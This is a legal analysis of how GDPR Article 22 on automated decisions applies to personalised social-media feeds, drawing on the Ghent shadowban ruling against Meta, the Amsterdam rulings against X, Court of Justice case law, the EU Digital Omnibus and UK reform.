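According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026 in a case under the DSA, TikTok's algorithm recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it. The Commission considers that endless and repeated exposure to content about sadness, isolation or body image can harm users' mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

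These preliminary findings concern how TikTok assesses and reduces risks across its service. They do not establish that the feed harmed a particular teenager or that it makes Article 22 decisions, but they are useful evidence that it has the potential to affect users significantly. The Commission attributes the harm to repetition, as the accumulation argument does, and a platform that has received such findings can hardly claim that the effect is unforeseeable.

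An effect on a child's health is at least as serious as the refusal of a phone contract. It also fits the Working Party's warning about vulnerable people. If the system had learned from the teenager's viewing that dieting videos hold their attention, the platform would be acting on the vulnerability even if the system held no entry such as "worried about weight". The platform would therefore have a weak defence if it relied on the missing entry to say that it never used "knowledge" of a vulnerability.

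Meta's own practices also suggest that ranking matters to young viewers. In its reply to the EDPB, Meta lists automated controls that rank diet tips and unsuitable exercise content lower in younger teenagers' feeds, and calls such protections critical. It warns that restricting automated decisions about minors would make these controls unworkable. That is a real concern, but a significance test can distinguish these controls from recommending such content, because hiding a diet video from a 14-year-old has little adverse effect, while showing the child hundreds of them may have a serious one.

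Causation would again be the hardest part to prove. The teenager may have searched for dieting videos because of an existing eating disorder, which the feed may have worsened but not started. Worsening an illness can also be a significant effect, but the claimant would need a log of what the app showed and when, and probably medical evidence. If the court also accepted the continuing profile as one decision, this claim would have a good chance of meeting the threshold, although the same system showing cookery videos to an adult would not meet it.

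## What courts have decided about reduced reach

Courts in Belgium and the Netherlands have applied Article 22 to platforms that made a person's posts harder to find, a practice users call shadowbanning. A shadowbanned user can still see other people's posts, but their own posts and account become invisible or harder to find (Universiteit Leiden, 2025). The platform often doesn't tell them, so they may notice only when their audience shrinks or someone says they can't find the account.

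Authors who had lost an audience brought these cases. A viewer who believes that a feed has changed their tastes could use only some of the courts' reasoning.

### A politician's Facebook page

In February 2021, Meta restricted the Facebook page of Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament for the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang. Meta cited a combination of factors, including the page's history of rule violations and their severity. The last posts it had acted against were photographs of a Nazi book burning, posted more than six months earlier, in June and July 2020.

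Vandendriessche sued Meta. A court in Bruges declined jurisdiction, but the Ghent Court of Appeal took the case and in October 2022 ordered Meta to suspend the restriction until the court reached a final decision, which it gave on 3 June 2024. *Shadowbanning Unveiled* (Taimur, van Den Bosch and De Hert, 2024) provides an English translation of both judgments.

Meta called the measure a "restriction" and Vandendriessche called it a "shadow ban". The court treated the terms as synonyms for any measure that reduces a page's organic reach, meaning the number of people who see its posts without the author paying. It relied on these figures:

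| Period | Average number of people reached per post |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 89,345 |
| March to December 2021 | 4,614 |
| 2022 | 24,284 |
| January to August 2023 | 21,199 |

Meta accepted that the restriction had applied from February 2021 until the end of that year.

### Why the shadowban counted and the deletions did not

Meta said that a human reviewer had made the final decision on every sanction against Vandendriessche, but it produced evidence of this for only one, the removal of a book-burning photograph. The court reasoned that Meta could have proved human review of the others if it had taken place, and concluded that those sanctions were solely automated.

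The court then found that deleting posts and placing warnings on the page had no legal consequences for Vandendriessche and did not significantly affect him, so Article 22 did not apply to them. It found that the shadowban did significantly affect him, because it greatly reduced his reach and Facebook is a very important medium for a politician. His average reach fell from about 54,400 people per post in January 2021 to about 2,700 in March.

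The court didn't explain why the deletions fell short. A likely reason is that a politician who loses one post can still reach the same audience with the next, whereas the shadowban reduced the reach of all his unpaid posts. The court also treated ten months of reduced reach as the effect of one decision, without considering whether the lower placement of any single post mattered.

The finding on warnings is harder to explain, because the court later awarded Vandendriessche €500 for the damage that a warning on his page and a notice on one of his adverts had done to his reputation. On the court's reasoning, a platform can cause harm that deserves compensation without crossing the threshold in Article 22.

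### The missing right to contest

The court accepted that Meta needed automated decisions to enforce its terms of service, so the contract exception applied. It also found that Meta had acted because of alleged rule violations, not Vandendriessche's political opinions, so the stricter rule for sensitive data did not apply.

But Meta still had to provide the Article 22 safeguards. Vandendriessche could object to some of the other sanctions, but Meta could not show any procedure for contesting the shadowban. His lawyers had written to Meta, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for a right to challenge the decision and receive a new one. It held that the lack of such a procedure was enough to make the shadowban unlawful.

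The court gave two other grounds. Meta's privacy policy did not disclose the automated decision-making, and Meta had not performed its contract in good faith. On good faith, the court attached great importance to the fact that Vandendriessche could still reach people by paying for adverts, which gave the impression that Meta imposed only sanctions that cost it nothing.

The court also applied the duty of disclosure to the deletions and warnings, and found them unlawful on that basis even though Article 22 did not cover them. If other courts agreed, platforms would have to tell viewers about automated decisions with minor effects. But this reading is doubtful, because Article 13(2)(f), on which the court relied, refers specifically to the automated decisions described in Article 22.

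### Counting the cost in adverts

Vandendriessche claimed €91,696.20 for adverts he had bought to reach his own followers. The court counted the €34,031.58 he had spent between 18 February and the end of 2021, then subtracted €7,252.55 for six adverts aimed only at people who did not follow him. It added €500 for reputational damage, bringing the award to €27,279.03 plus interest.

Meta objected that the claimant had paid for nearly all the adverts from a parliamentary allowance. The court replied that without the shadowban he would have spent the allowance on other professional expenses.

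*The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes the Ghent decision as based on the GDPR's provisions on automated decision-making. This is mostly right, but the court also relied on good faith, so we can't tell from the award how much a breach of Article 22 alone would be worth.

### Why the reach did not recover

Vandendriessche argued that the shadowban must still be in force because his posts reached only about 27% as many people in 2022 as in 2020. The court provisionally agreed in its 2022 judgment but changed its mind after examining the evidence in full.

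Meta said that in early 2021 it had reduced content about social issues in everyone's feeds. The court thought this might partly explain the lower reach. Vandendriessche could have tested the explanation by comparing his figures with those of party colleagues since 2020, but had not. The court therefore declined to appoint an expert or to order Meta to release figures for other politicians.

A feedback loop could also explain part of the loss, though the judgment doesn't discuss this. Meta told the court that a post's reach depends partly on how much a page's followers interact with its content. For ten months few people saw Vandendriessche's posts, so the system would have had few recent reactions to learn from. It might then have predicted little interest in new posts even after Meta lifted the restriction. In that case, the shadowban would have caused some of the loss that came after it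 ended.

The court left open whether Article 22 can apply to a general change in ranking, because Vandendriessche claimed that a personal restriction had continued. Even with three years of reach figures and two reports from an engineer, he could not distinguish a personal restriction from a general change. Viewers would usually have less evidence, and their complaints are more likely to concern the general ranking system.

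### A keyword filter on X

Danny Mekić, a privacy activist and doctoral candidate in Leiden, posted on X on 11 October 2023 about an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. The post quoted criticism of the plan and contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system flagged the post, and Mekić learned from other users that his account and posts had stopped appearing in searches.

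X lifted the restriction on 16 October after a further review found it unjustified, but did not tell Mekić. He had meanwhile asked X for his personal data and for an explanation of any automated decisions. A month later, X referred him to parts of its privacy policy, and he went to court.

On 4 July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court rejected X's argument that its restriction of an account was not an automated decision because people had set the detection system's parameters (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024, para. 4.22). The court found it irrelevant that people had made the system, because nobody had taken part in the decision to restrict the account. It held that human involvement requires the kind of review that the Article 29 Working Party describes.

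In paragraph 4.23, the court found that the restriction could significantly affect Mekić. It made him harder to find and reduced his reach, which affected his work because he used the account to promote himself professionally. The court also considered the possible consequences of an association with child abuse. If X had reported him to NCMEC, an American organisation that combats such abuse, he might have faced a criminal complaint in the United States and been unable to enter the country.

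Later in the same decision, the court found too little evidence that X had made such a report. It had therefore given weight to a consequence that Mekić had not proved. This fits the Article 29 Working Party's test, quoted by the court, which covers a decision's potential effects. But the court did not estimate how likely the consequence was, and several things would have had to go wrong before a hidden account led to trouble at a border.

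The restriction lasted only five days, compared with about ten months in the Ghent case. A short restriction can evidently be significant if it affects someone's work and could have serious consequences.

The Amsterdam court faulted X only for how it had informed Mekić about the restriction. It accepted that X had a responsibility to protect its platform, and it did not hold that the restriction itself breached Article 22. The article mattered because people affected by decisions it covers have a right to information about the logic involved and the expected consequences. The court found that X should have told Mekić about the restriction when imposing it. When he asked, X should have named the factors it had considered, in enough detail for him to understand and contest the decision. The court ordered X to provide the missing information or pay €4,000 a day.

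In a separate ruling the next day, the same court found that X had broken its contract with Mekić and its duty under the DSA to explain the restriction, and awarded him $1.87 of his subscription fee, according to Leerssen.

### The appeal over X's moderation notes

X gave Mekić notes from Guano, its internal log of actions taken on an account, but blacked out large parts of them as trade secrets, and it also appealed. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that he had received only about 10% of the data X held on him. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion on the dispute by Irion, Leerssen and Metikos, discusses whether the hidden information was a trade secret and how to weigh secrecy against the right of access.

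The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026 (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2026:961). According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the full notes, considered X's objections section by section and rejected most of them. X could not explain why showing Mekić the labels for content unsuitable for a workplace would help anyone evade its systems. The labels from its advertising system reflected only a level of reliability and did not reveal how the system worked.

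X could withhold the names of employees. It had to give the dates of automated actions but could withhold the exact times, because people running bots might exploit knowledge of how fast its systems respond.

In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the court had applied the right of access in Article 15 without reinterpreting it. She added that companies can successfully rely on the grounds for refusal only in exceptional circumstances.

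It would be unsafe to cite the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling on X as support for the district court's finding of a significant effect, because neither ICTRecht nor van Bruggen mentions Article 22 when discussing it. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) describes the ruling in its title as clarifying access rights "in automated moderation decisions", but people have a right of access to their personal data whether or not Article 22 applies.

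### Reasoning that viewers could use

The Amsterdam court's reasoning about parameters applies equally to the weights in a feed. The Ghent court's approach to evidence also helps, because the court expected Meta to document the human review that Meta claimed had taken place.

Both courts considered what the restriction meant for the particular claimant, given his work, rather than for an average user. A viewer with a particular vulnerability, such as the teenager shown dieting videos, could ask for the same individual assessment. The Amsterdam court was also willing to consider possible consequences, which would help because a viewer can rarely prove that a feed caused a change.

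The Ghent judgment gives some support to the argument that many small selections can belong to one decision. Meta's restriction reduced the reach of successive posts, and the court assessed the restriction as a whole. But Meta had imposed it at a particular time, so the judgment is weaker authority for treating a constantly changing profile as one decision.

Viewers would also face the court's finding that deleting a politician's post does not significantly affect the politician. If that is right, leaving one post out of a viewer's feed will hardly ever significantly affect the viewer.

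### What an author can prove and a viewer cannot

The shadowban affected Vandendriessche significantly, but its effect on each person who would otherwise have seen his posts was probably trivial. While it was in force, his average post reached almost 85,000 fewer people than in 2020, and he lost about 95% of his reach. Each viewer lost a few items from a feed that probably contained hundreds of others, and could still visit his page.

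Authors can also compare their reach before and after a restriction. Vandendriessche had monthly figures, and his wish for an audience did not change when Meta reduced his reach. A viewer whose feed has been personalised since they joined has no earlier period for comparison.

Some users who post content also have trouble proving that their reach was restricted. Leerssen points out that a user can check for removal from search by searching for the account, but that a lower position in recommendations is harder to detect. Users who challenge such restrictions may therefore have difficulty meeting the burden of proof. A viewer would also have to prove an effect on their own choices.

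Remedies are also easier for authors than for viewers. X could return Mekić's account to its search results, and Vandendriessche could use his advertising bills to show a financial loss. Deleting a viewer's profile would change what the system recommends next, but it would not restore their earlier tastes. Few viewers could show such a loss, although a nurse who took a lower-paid job because of a job board's recommendations might be able to.

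The courts in Ghent and Amsterdam did not have to decide a viewer's claim under Article 22. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) concerned users' feeds, but it was a dispute about the Digital Services Act.

Viewers might do better with a collective action, in which an organisation sues on behalf of many people. Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie (2024), a Dutch foundation that investigates large-scale data processing, has brought collective actions against X, TikTok and Meta in Amsterdam. In a case about changed preferences, an organisation could pay for experts and use experiments on groups of users, which an individual could rarely afford. The organisation would still have to connect the average results to effects on individuals.

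## When the law would allow a covered recommendation

A platform whose recommendations fall under Article 22(1) may still make them if they are necessary for its contract with the user, if a law authorises them or if the user explicitly consents. In the shadowban case, the Ghent Court of Appeal accepted that Meta needed automated decisions to enforce its terms of service, so the contract exception applied. A platform would find it harder to use that exception for a personalised feed, because the Court of Justice has doubted that Facebook needs a personalised feed.

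### Whether the contract requires personalisation

The Court's July 2023 judgment in Meta Platforms (C-252/21) arose from a 2019 decision by Germany's competition authority, which prohibited Facebook from requiring people who used it to accept the collection of data about their activity on other websites and apps. Meta argued that it needed the data to perform its contract with users, partly because it offered them personalised content.

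The Court held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" for a purpose integral to what the contract promises the user. The company must show that it could not achieve the main object of the contract without the processing, and that no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. Processing is not necessary just because the contract mentions it or because it is useful. The Court accepted that personalised content is useful to Facebook's users, but it thought Meta could offer them an equivalent service without it. Personalisation therefore did not appear indispensable, subject to the German court's findings.

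The Court was interpreting Article 6(1)(b), which gives companies a legal basis for any processing that a contract requires. Article 22(2)(a) uses almost the same wording for decisions. A court could read that wording more loosely, but it would be odd to make a decision with serious effects easier to justify than an ordinary use of data.

A short-video app might reply that personalisation is the service, because people open a "For You" feed to see what the app picks for them, whereas they join Facebook to keep up with friends. This argument has some merit. In its 2019 guidelines on contracts for online services, the EDPB accepted that personalised content can be an intrinsic and expected part of some services. It did not extend this to personalisation that a company adds to increase engagement and that isn't integral to using the service.

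The app's operator would also have to explain why the app can't work without a profile when comparable services do. X has a chronological feed, and EU platform rules require the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. In the TikTok experiment described earlier, people used the feed less and enjoyed it less when it was less personalised, so the operator could argue that a feed without profiling isn't equivalent. The Court didn't say how much worse an alternative can be and still count as equivalent.

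The exception fits better where the user has asked for a selection. A nurse who tells a job board to send nursing posts within 20 kilometres has requested a service that the board can't provide without using the nurse's profession and location. But the board can provide it without learning from clicks that the nurse tends to open lower-paid posts. The contract may therefore cover the filtering the nurse asked for but not the learning that produces a feedback loop.

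Platforms can also argue that the volume of posts makes automation necessary. The Article 29 Working Party gave the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A feed involves far larger numbers, and no staff could rank it by hand. Software must therefore do the ranking, but it doesn't have to rank by a prediction about the user, since it can also sort posts by date.

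### Whether any law authorises it

Under Article 22(2)(b), an EU or national law can authorise automated decisions if it also lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. Germany has used the exception for certain decisions about insurance claims.

No EU law appears to authorise personalised ranking in this sense. The DSA comes closest, because it regulates recommender systems and requires very large platforms to offer an alternative without profiling. But it leaves the GDPR's rules intact, and a law can regulate an activity without making every instance of it lawful. This weakens the argument a platform could make that the legislature must have considered the profiled version lawful because it required an alternative instead of banning profiling.

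A member state could not simply pass a law declaring feeds lawful, either. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a national law authorising automated decisions must also respect the GDPR's general principles and its list of legal bases, and it doubted that the German provision on credit scoring met this requirement. A narrower law that required platforms to hide dieting videos from children, and let the child or a parent contest mistakes, could authorise that filter but not the rest of the feed.

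### Consent before anyone knows the effect

Valid consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and Article 22 also requires it to be explicit. The user must make an express statement, for example by ticking an empty box beside a clear description of what they are accepting, so installing an app and starting to scroll is not enough.

In Meta Platforms, the Court held that users can give a dominant company free and valid consent, but that they must be able to refuse processing that the contract doesn't need and still use the service. The company has to offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

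Those words led to a long dispute about advertising. In 2024, the EDPB issued an opinion that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between consenting and paying. The EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge because the opinion has no binding legal effects, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026). An appeal is pending. For ranking, a platform can avoid the dispute by offering a free chronological feed. It would probably lose some viewing time, but it could still show adverts.

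Making the consent informed is harder. The GDPR requires a platform that makes Article 22 decisions to explain their significance and likely consequences. A notice that describes recommendations as "content you'll love" covers the prediction of a user's taste but not any effect the recommendations have on it. The platform may not know that effect either, because click records alone don't show how much a user's taste has changed.

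A platform could run experiments first and tell new users what happened to the participants. X, for example, could say that users who switched to its algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023 became more likely to follow conservative accounts. That would be much more informative than the usual notice, but it would still describe an average, and nobody could tell a new user what the feed would do to them.

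Consent also has to be specific, and recommenders keep changing. X has adjusted its weights several times since August 2026. A user's consent probably still covers the feed after a small change in the weight given to a like, but it is less likely to cover a change of purpose, for example if a feed that ranked posts by relevance starts ranking them by how long they keep people in the app.

### Why withdrawal doesn't restore the old taste

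Under Article 7(3), a user can withdraw consent at any time, and the platform must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful.

For most data this is a reasonable compromise. A customer who withdraws consent to a marketing newsletter stops receiving it and is roughly where they were before. But a listener whose taste moved from rock to jazz over two years keeps the new taste after the app stops personalising. Users also keep following the accounts that the ranking led them to follow, as in the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

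The change may also affect whether the user wants to withdraw consent. Suppose a user who likes topics A and B equally would have refused a feed that would turn them into a fan of A. A year later the feed has done so, and the user is happy with it. They have no reason to withdraw, but their satisfaction is poor evidence that they would have agreed at the start had they known how the feed would change them. The GDPR gives the earlier preference no special status. The test is whether the original consent was valid and whether the user has since withdrawn it.

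A platform could reduce this problem by asking for consent again. The EDPB recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals, though the GDPR sets no expiry date. If the platform showed the user that topic A had grown from 60% of their feed to 96%, the second consent would be better informed than the first, but the feed would already have influenced the user giving it.

### The comparison with education

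People often agree to influences whose results they can't foresee. A student who enrols on a music course expects it to change what they hear in a piece and perhaps what they enjoy. They can't know in advance what it will be like to love Bartók, and they can't undo the taste by dropping out, but nobody concludes that their enrolment was invalid. People also choose therapists, religious communities and running clubs partly because they want to change.

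This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can validly consent to a change in their preferences. If consent required people to know exactly who they will become, that requirement would rule out most of the decisions they consider their own.

It helps an ordinary feed less. The student knows that the course is meant to change them and can read the syllabus to see how. Their teacher has a professional duty to consider what is good for them. A feed's user has usually agreed to see things they already like, and the direction of any change may depend on which posts happened to appear in the first week. The ranker may also favour whatever gets a reaction, whether or not the resulting change benefits the user.

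A feed could meet this standard, though some education does not. A music app might offer to broaden a listener's taste towards jazz over six months, explain how it will choose the tracks and show the listener how much their taste has changed. Explicit consent to that would be hard to fault, even though the listener couldn't know how much they would come to like jazz. Most consent to feeds is weak because the platform never mentions its influence on users' preferences.

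Children depend on adults both at school and on a platform. If a platform relies on consent to process the data of a child under 16, Article 8 requires a parent's authorisation. Member states may lower that age to 13. The parents of the 14-year-old who is shown dieting videos could inspect a school's curriculum, but they could hardly predict what the feed would show after a few weeks. Given Recital 71's warning about children, a cautious platform would not rely on a parent's consent for a feed with serious effects.

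### Politics and health in a viewing history

Under Article 22(4), a contract is not enough if a decision is based on special categories of data, such as political opinions or health. The platform also needs explicit consent to the use of those data or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Since the Court of Justice's August 2022 judgment in OT (C-184/20), it has been a weak defence for platforms to say that they never ask for such data. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published part of each declaration online, which could include the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can infer the partner's sex from it, and hence something about the declarant's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data from which people can deduce such information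 counts as processing special categories of data.

The Court went further in Meta Platforms, holding that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set. In a 2024 case about online pharmacy orders, the Court treated the orders as health data even though the customers might have been buying the medicines for someone else.

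Feeds allow similar deductions, and several weak clues can combine into a strong one. Suppose 10% of users support a certain party, and 40% of its supporters but only 4% of other users follow a particular commentator. A user who follows the commentator has about a 53% chance of supporting the party. If they also follow a second commentator with the same figures, and the two follows are independent within each group, the odds of support become

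$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.40}{0.04} \times \frac{0.40}{0.04} \approx 11.1$$

to 1, or a probability of about 92%. The Court has not said how probable an inference must be before the data count as sensitive.

It is also unclear when a decision is "based on" such data. A network like X's contains no entry for a user's party. The Ghent court took a narrow view when it found that Meta had restricted Vandendriessche's page because of alleged rule violations, not his political opinions. On that approach, a platform could argue that it ranks by predicted interest and not by political opinion.

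That defence is less convincing for a feed than for a sanction. The platform can apply its rules without considering a politician's views, but a ranker that shows someone one party's posts because they liked that party's earlier posts is using evidence of their opinions. A practical test would be to remove the politically revealing items from the user's history and rank the posts again. If the order hardly changes, the ranking wasn't based on those items.

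The opposite objection is that almost any record reveals something sensitive if one looks hard enough, so a broad reading would bring nearly every personalised service under the restriction. A court could limit the restriction to cases where the inference is reasonably strong and affects the result. Many large social and video feeds would probably still meet that test for some users. For those users, explicit consent is probably the only exception a platform could use.

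### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change the contract exception so that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it instead. It would also recast the right in Article 22(1) as a permission. The exceptions for authorising laws and explicit consent would stay the same.

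In *Beyond Simplification*, EDRi warned that the looser contract test could make automated decisions the default in employment and credit. Barczentewicz favours the reform and considers the clarification about contracts its most useful change to Article 22.

Both may be right about lending, where a bank clerk could decide instead of the software. The change would matter much less for feeds, because platforms already have a good answer to the suggestion that humans could do the ranking, and the clarification doesn't address whether the software needs to profile anyone. The obstacle from Meta Platforms is that a chronological feed, which is also automated, could replace a personalised one. Under the accompanying recital, a controller should use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. A platform would therefore have to argue that a chronological feed is less effective,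 which again depends on what the service is for.

According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22. A reworded article had returned by May. Barczentewicz explains that the May version preserved the prohibition in principle from SCHUFA but kept the clarification about contracts in Recital 38.

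The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, takes the same approach. However, it requires "such processing" to be necessary for the contract, where the 2016 text requires "the decision" to be. This small change could matter for feeds because Meta Platforms was a judgment about processing, so its test would apply more directly.

Barczentewicz complains that the Council also gave the EDPB the task of specifying criteria for Article 22 decisions based on profiling. The EDPB already has a similar task under Article 70, which refers to the exceptions in Article 22(2). The June draft moves those exceptions into paragraph 1 and changes the reference to match. But paragraph 1 also contains the "similarly significant effect" threshold, so the EDPB could cite the new reference to support guidance on which recommenders meet that threshold.

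The package's other provisions on AI don't add an exception to Article 22 that a platform could use for its ranker. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the privacy group led by Max Schrems, criticises Article 88bis in the Council's October text because it believes the article would make processing personal data "in the context of AI" lawful almost automatically. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* describes the change more cautiously, as allowing AI training on the basis of a company's legitimate interest, with a right to object. On either account, Article 88bis supplies a legal basis for processing, which is not one of the exceptions in Article 22. The June draft would also permit some "incidental and residual" sensitive data in AI systems, but a feed that ranks by a user's political likes isn't using them incidentally, and the draft leaves the stricter conditions for automated decisions in place.

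The reform was still unfinished in December 2026. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's October position, although noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI provision. The text kept changing during the year, and in May the rule on AI and legitimate interest was only a recital, so the June wording of Article 22 may not be final either.

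Parliament has no agreed position. Two committees share the file, with Aura Salla leading for industry and Marina Kaljurand for civil liberties. MLex reported that their June draft report largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from Kaljurand's committee. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 subsequent amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy. In March, EU leaders had called for a deal before the end of 2026, but Parliament's timetable now rules that out.

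### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept a copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that copy with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Article 22A keeps the threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect and defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. The decision-maker must consider how far profiling produced the decision when judging whether human involvement was meaningful.

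The main difference is that a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most significant automated decisions. It can rely on an ordinary legal basis, such as its legitimate interests, if it offers the safeguards in Article 22C. These include telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for decisions based "entirely or partly" on special categories of data. Such a decision requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it. The word "partly" could extend this rule to many feeds that learn from political or health-related behaviour. But British courts may take a narrower view of which inferences count as special category data, because they don't have to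 follow OT, which the Court of Justice decided after Brexit.

The table assumes that a recommender makes solely automated decisions with similarly significant effects.

| Version | Starting point | Feed without sensitive data | Feed that relies on inferred politics or health |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law now | Prohibited without an exception | Explicit consent, or a contract that really requires personalisation | Explicit consent in nearly all cases |
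| Commission, November 2025 | Allowed only with an exception | The same, even if a human could decide | Explicit consent in nearly all cases |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Prohibited without an exception | The same, with the point about humans in a recital | Explicit consent in nearly all cases |
| UK law now | Allowed with safeguards | An ordinary legal basis | Explicit consent in nearly all cases |

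The choice between the EU versions would probably make little difference for a job board that steers a nurse towards lower-paid posts. In Britain, the board might not need the nurse's consent, so the nurse's protection would depend much more on the right to contest the ranking.

The British government can also change which systems the rules cover. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether a type of decision has a similarly significant effect. A minister could bring job recommendations within the rules or exclude entertainment feeds, without waiting for a court to decide.

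## What human review and contestation could achieve

A platform that relies on a contract or on explicit consent to make Article 22 decisions must still give users the safeguards in Article 22(3): human intervention, a chance to express their view and a way to contest the decision. These safeguards work fairly well for a refused loan, because the applicant knows about the refusal and a bank employee can look at a payslip that the software didn't have. But even a careful, honest review may change nothing for a user who thinks their feed is based on an inaccurate profile, because the reviewer relies on the same record as the software.

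### What each safeguard requires

Human intervention means someone at the platform examines the decision and can change it. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, this person should assess all the relevant data, including anything the user adds. A support agent who can only explain how the feed works does not meet that standard.

The right to express a view lets the user supply information that the software lacked. A loan applicant might explain that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. The closest equivalent in most feeds is a "not interested" button, but pressing it only gives the software one more signal, and no person reads it. The button also applies to a single post, while the user may object to the platform's whole profile of them. Article 22 does not specify how much weight the platform must give to the user's view.

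Contesting a decision means asking for a new one, and Vandendriessche had no procedure for doing that in the Ghent case. For a feed, a new decision is useful only if it affects future rankings, so the reviewer needs the power to change the user's profile or the way the ranker uses it.

### The right to an explanation

Users can't contest a ranking effectively without some idea of why the system produced it. The main authority on what a company must tell them is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned the customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The credit-scoring company's assessment had led to the refusal, but the score it sent her suggested very good credit standing. The company added only that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

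The Court held that under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an Article 22 decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It reasoned that people who don't understand a decision can't properly state their view or contest it. They must be able to tell which of their data the company used, and the company can't refuse to explain because its system is complicated. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

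An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose more, including the formula, the customer's value for each factor and a list of scores covering a year, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not make that list a general requirement. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret.

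A platform can easily give a user an explanation of this kind that is true but misleading. In the earlier example, a user who liked topics A and B equally ended up with a feed that was 96% A. The platform could explain that more clicks on B would have produced more posts about B. But if the last round had 1,000 posts, only 38 were about B. If the user had clicked on all 38, and on half of the posts about A as before, A would still have received 93% of the clicks. The system's rule would then have made the next round 99% A.

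The user would learn much more from an explanation of how their feed would differ if the system had shown them different items. For example, if the first round had contained 40% A instead of 60%, the feed would now be 4% A. The Court did not have to consider this kind of explanation, because a credit scorer doesn't normally choose which debts a person gets the chance to repay. But a log of what a platform showed a particular user is probably personal data about them, and the platform would have to mention that exposure to describe the procedure it actually applied.

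Even good explanations may be hard to use. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed experts in law and AI several technical explanations of an automated credit decision. The experts found them hard to understand and thought they lacked information. The study was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews, but its participants knew far more about the subject than most users of a feed.

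### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives examples of failed human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. This tendency to defer to a machine is called automation bias.

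Other reviewers can see a problem but lack the power to fix it. In 2020, the English exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. A platform's reviewer would be in a similar position if they could hide a post but not edit the profile used to recommend it.

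The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists measures that could improve human review. Reviewers should be trained on automation bias, have explicit authority to override the system and have a limited caseload. The organisation should sometimes test how they decide without the system's output, and should display the system's confidence in each result. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, not as a test of legal compliance, but a platform could use most of it.

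Confidence scores could make matters worse in a feed. A system that has shown a user almost nothing but A will predict with high confidence that the next click will be on A, and a reviewer may take this confidence as evidence that the user prefers A.

### "This is not me"

Suppose the user with the 96% feed writes to the platform, "This is not me." The complaint goes to a trained reviewer who has an hour to spend on it and the power to change the profile.

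The reviewer opens the record of the latest round and finds 481 clicks on posts about A and 19 on posts about B. They check that the clicks came from this user and that the system calculated the 96% correctly. The system predicted that the user would keep clicking mostly on A, and the user did. The reviewer confirms the prediction and closes the case.

The reviewer's conclusion is right on the evidence of the 500 clicks. The record of those clicks is accurate, so it isn't obvious what a right to rectify inaccurate data would correct. The EDPS recommends a second, independent reviewer for high-stakes decisions, but another person who read the same clicks would reach the same conclusion.

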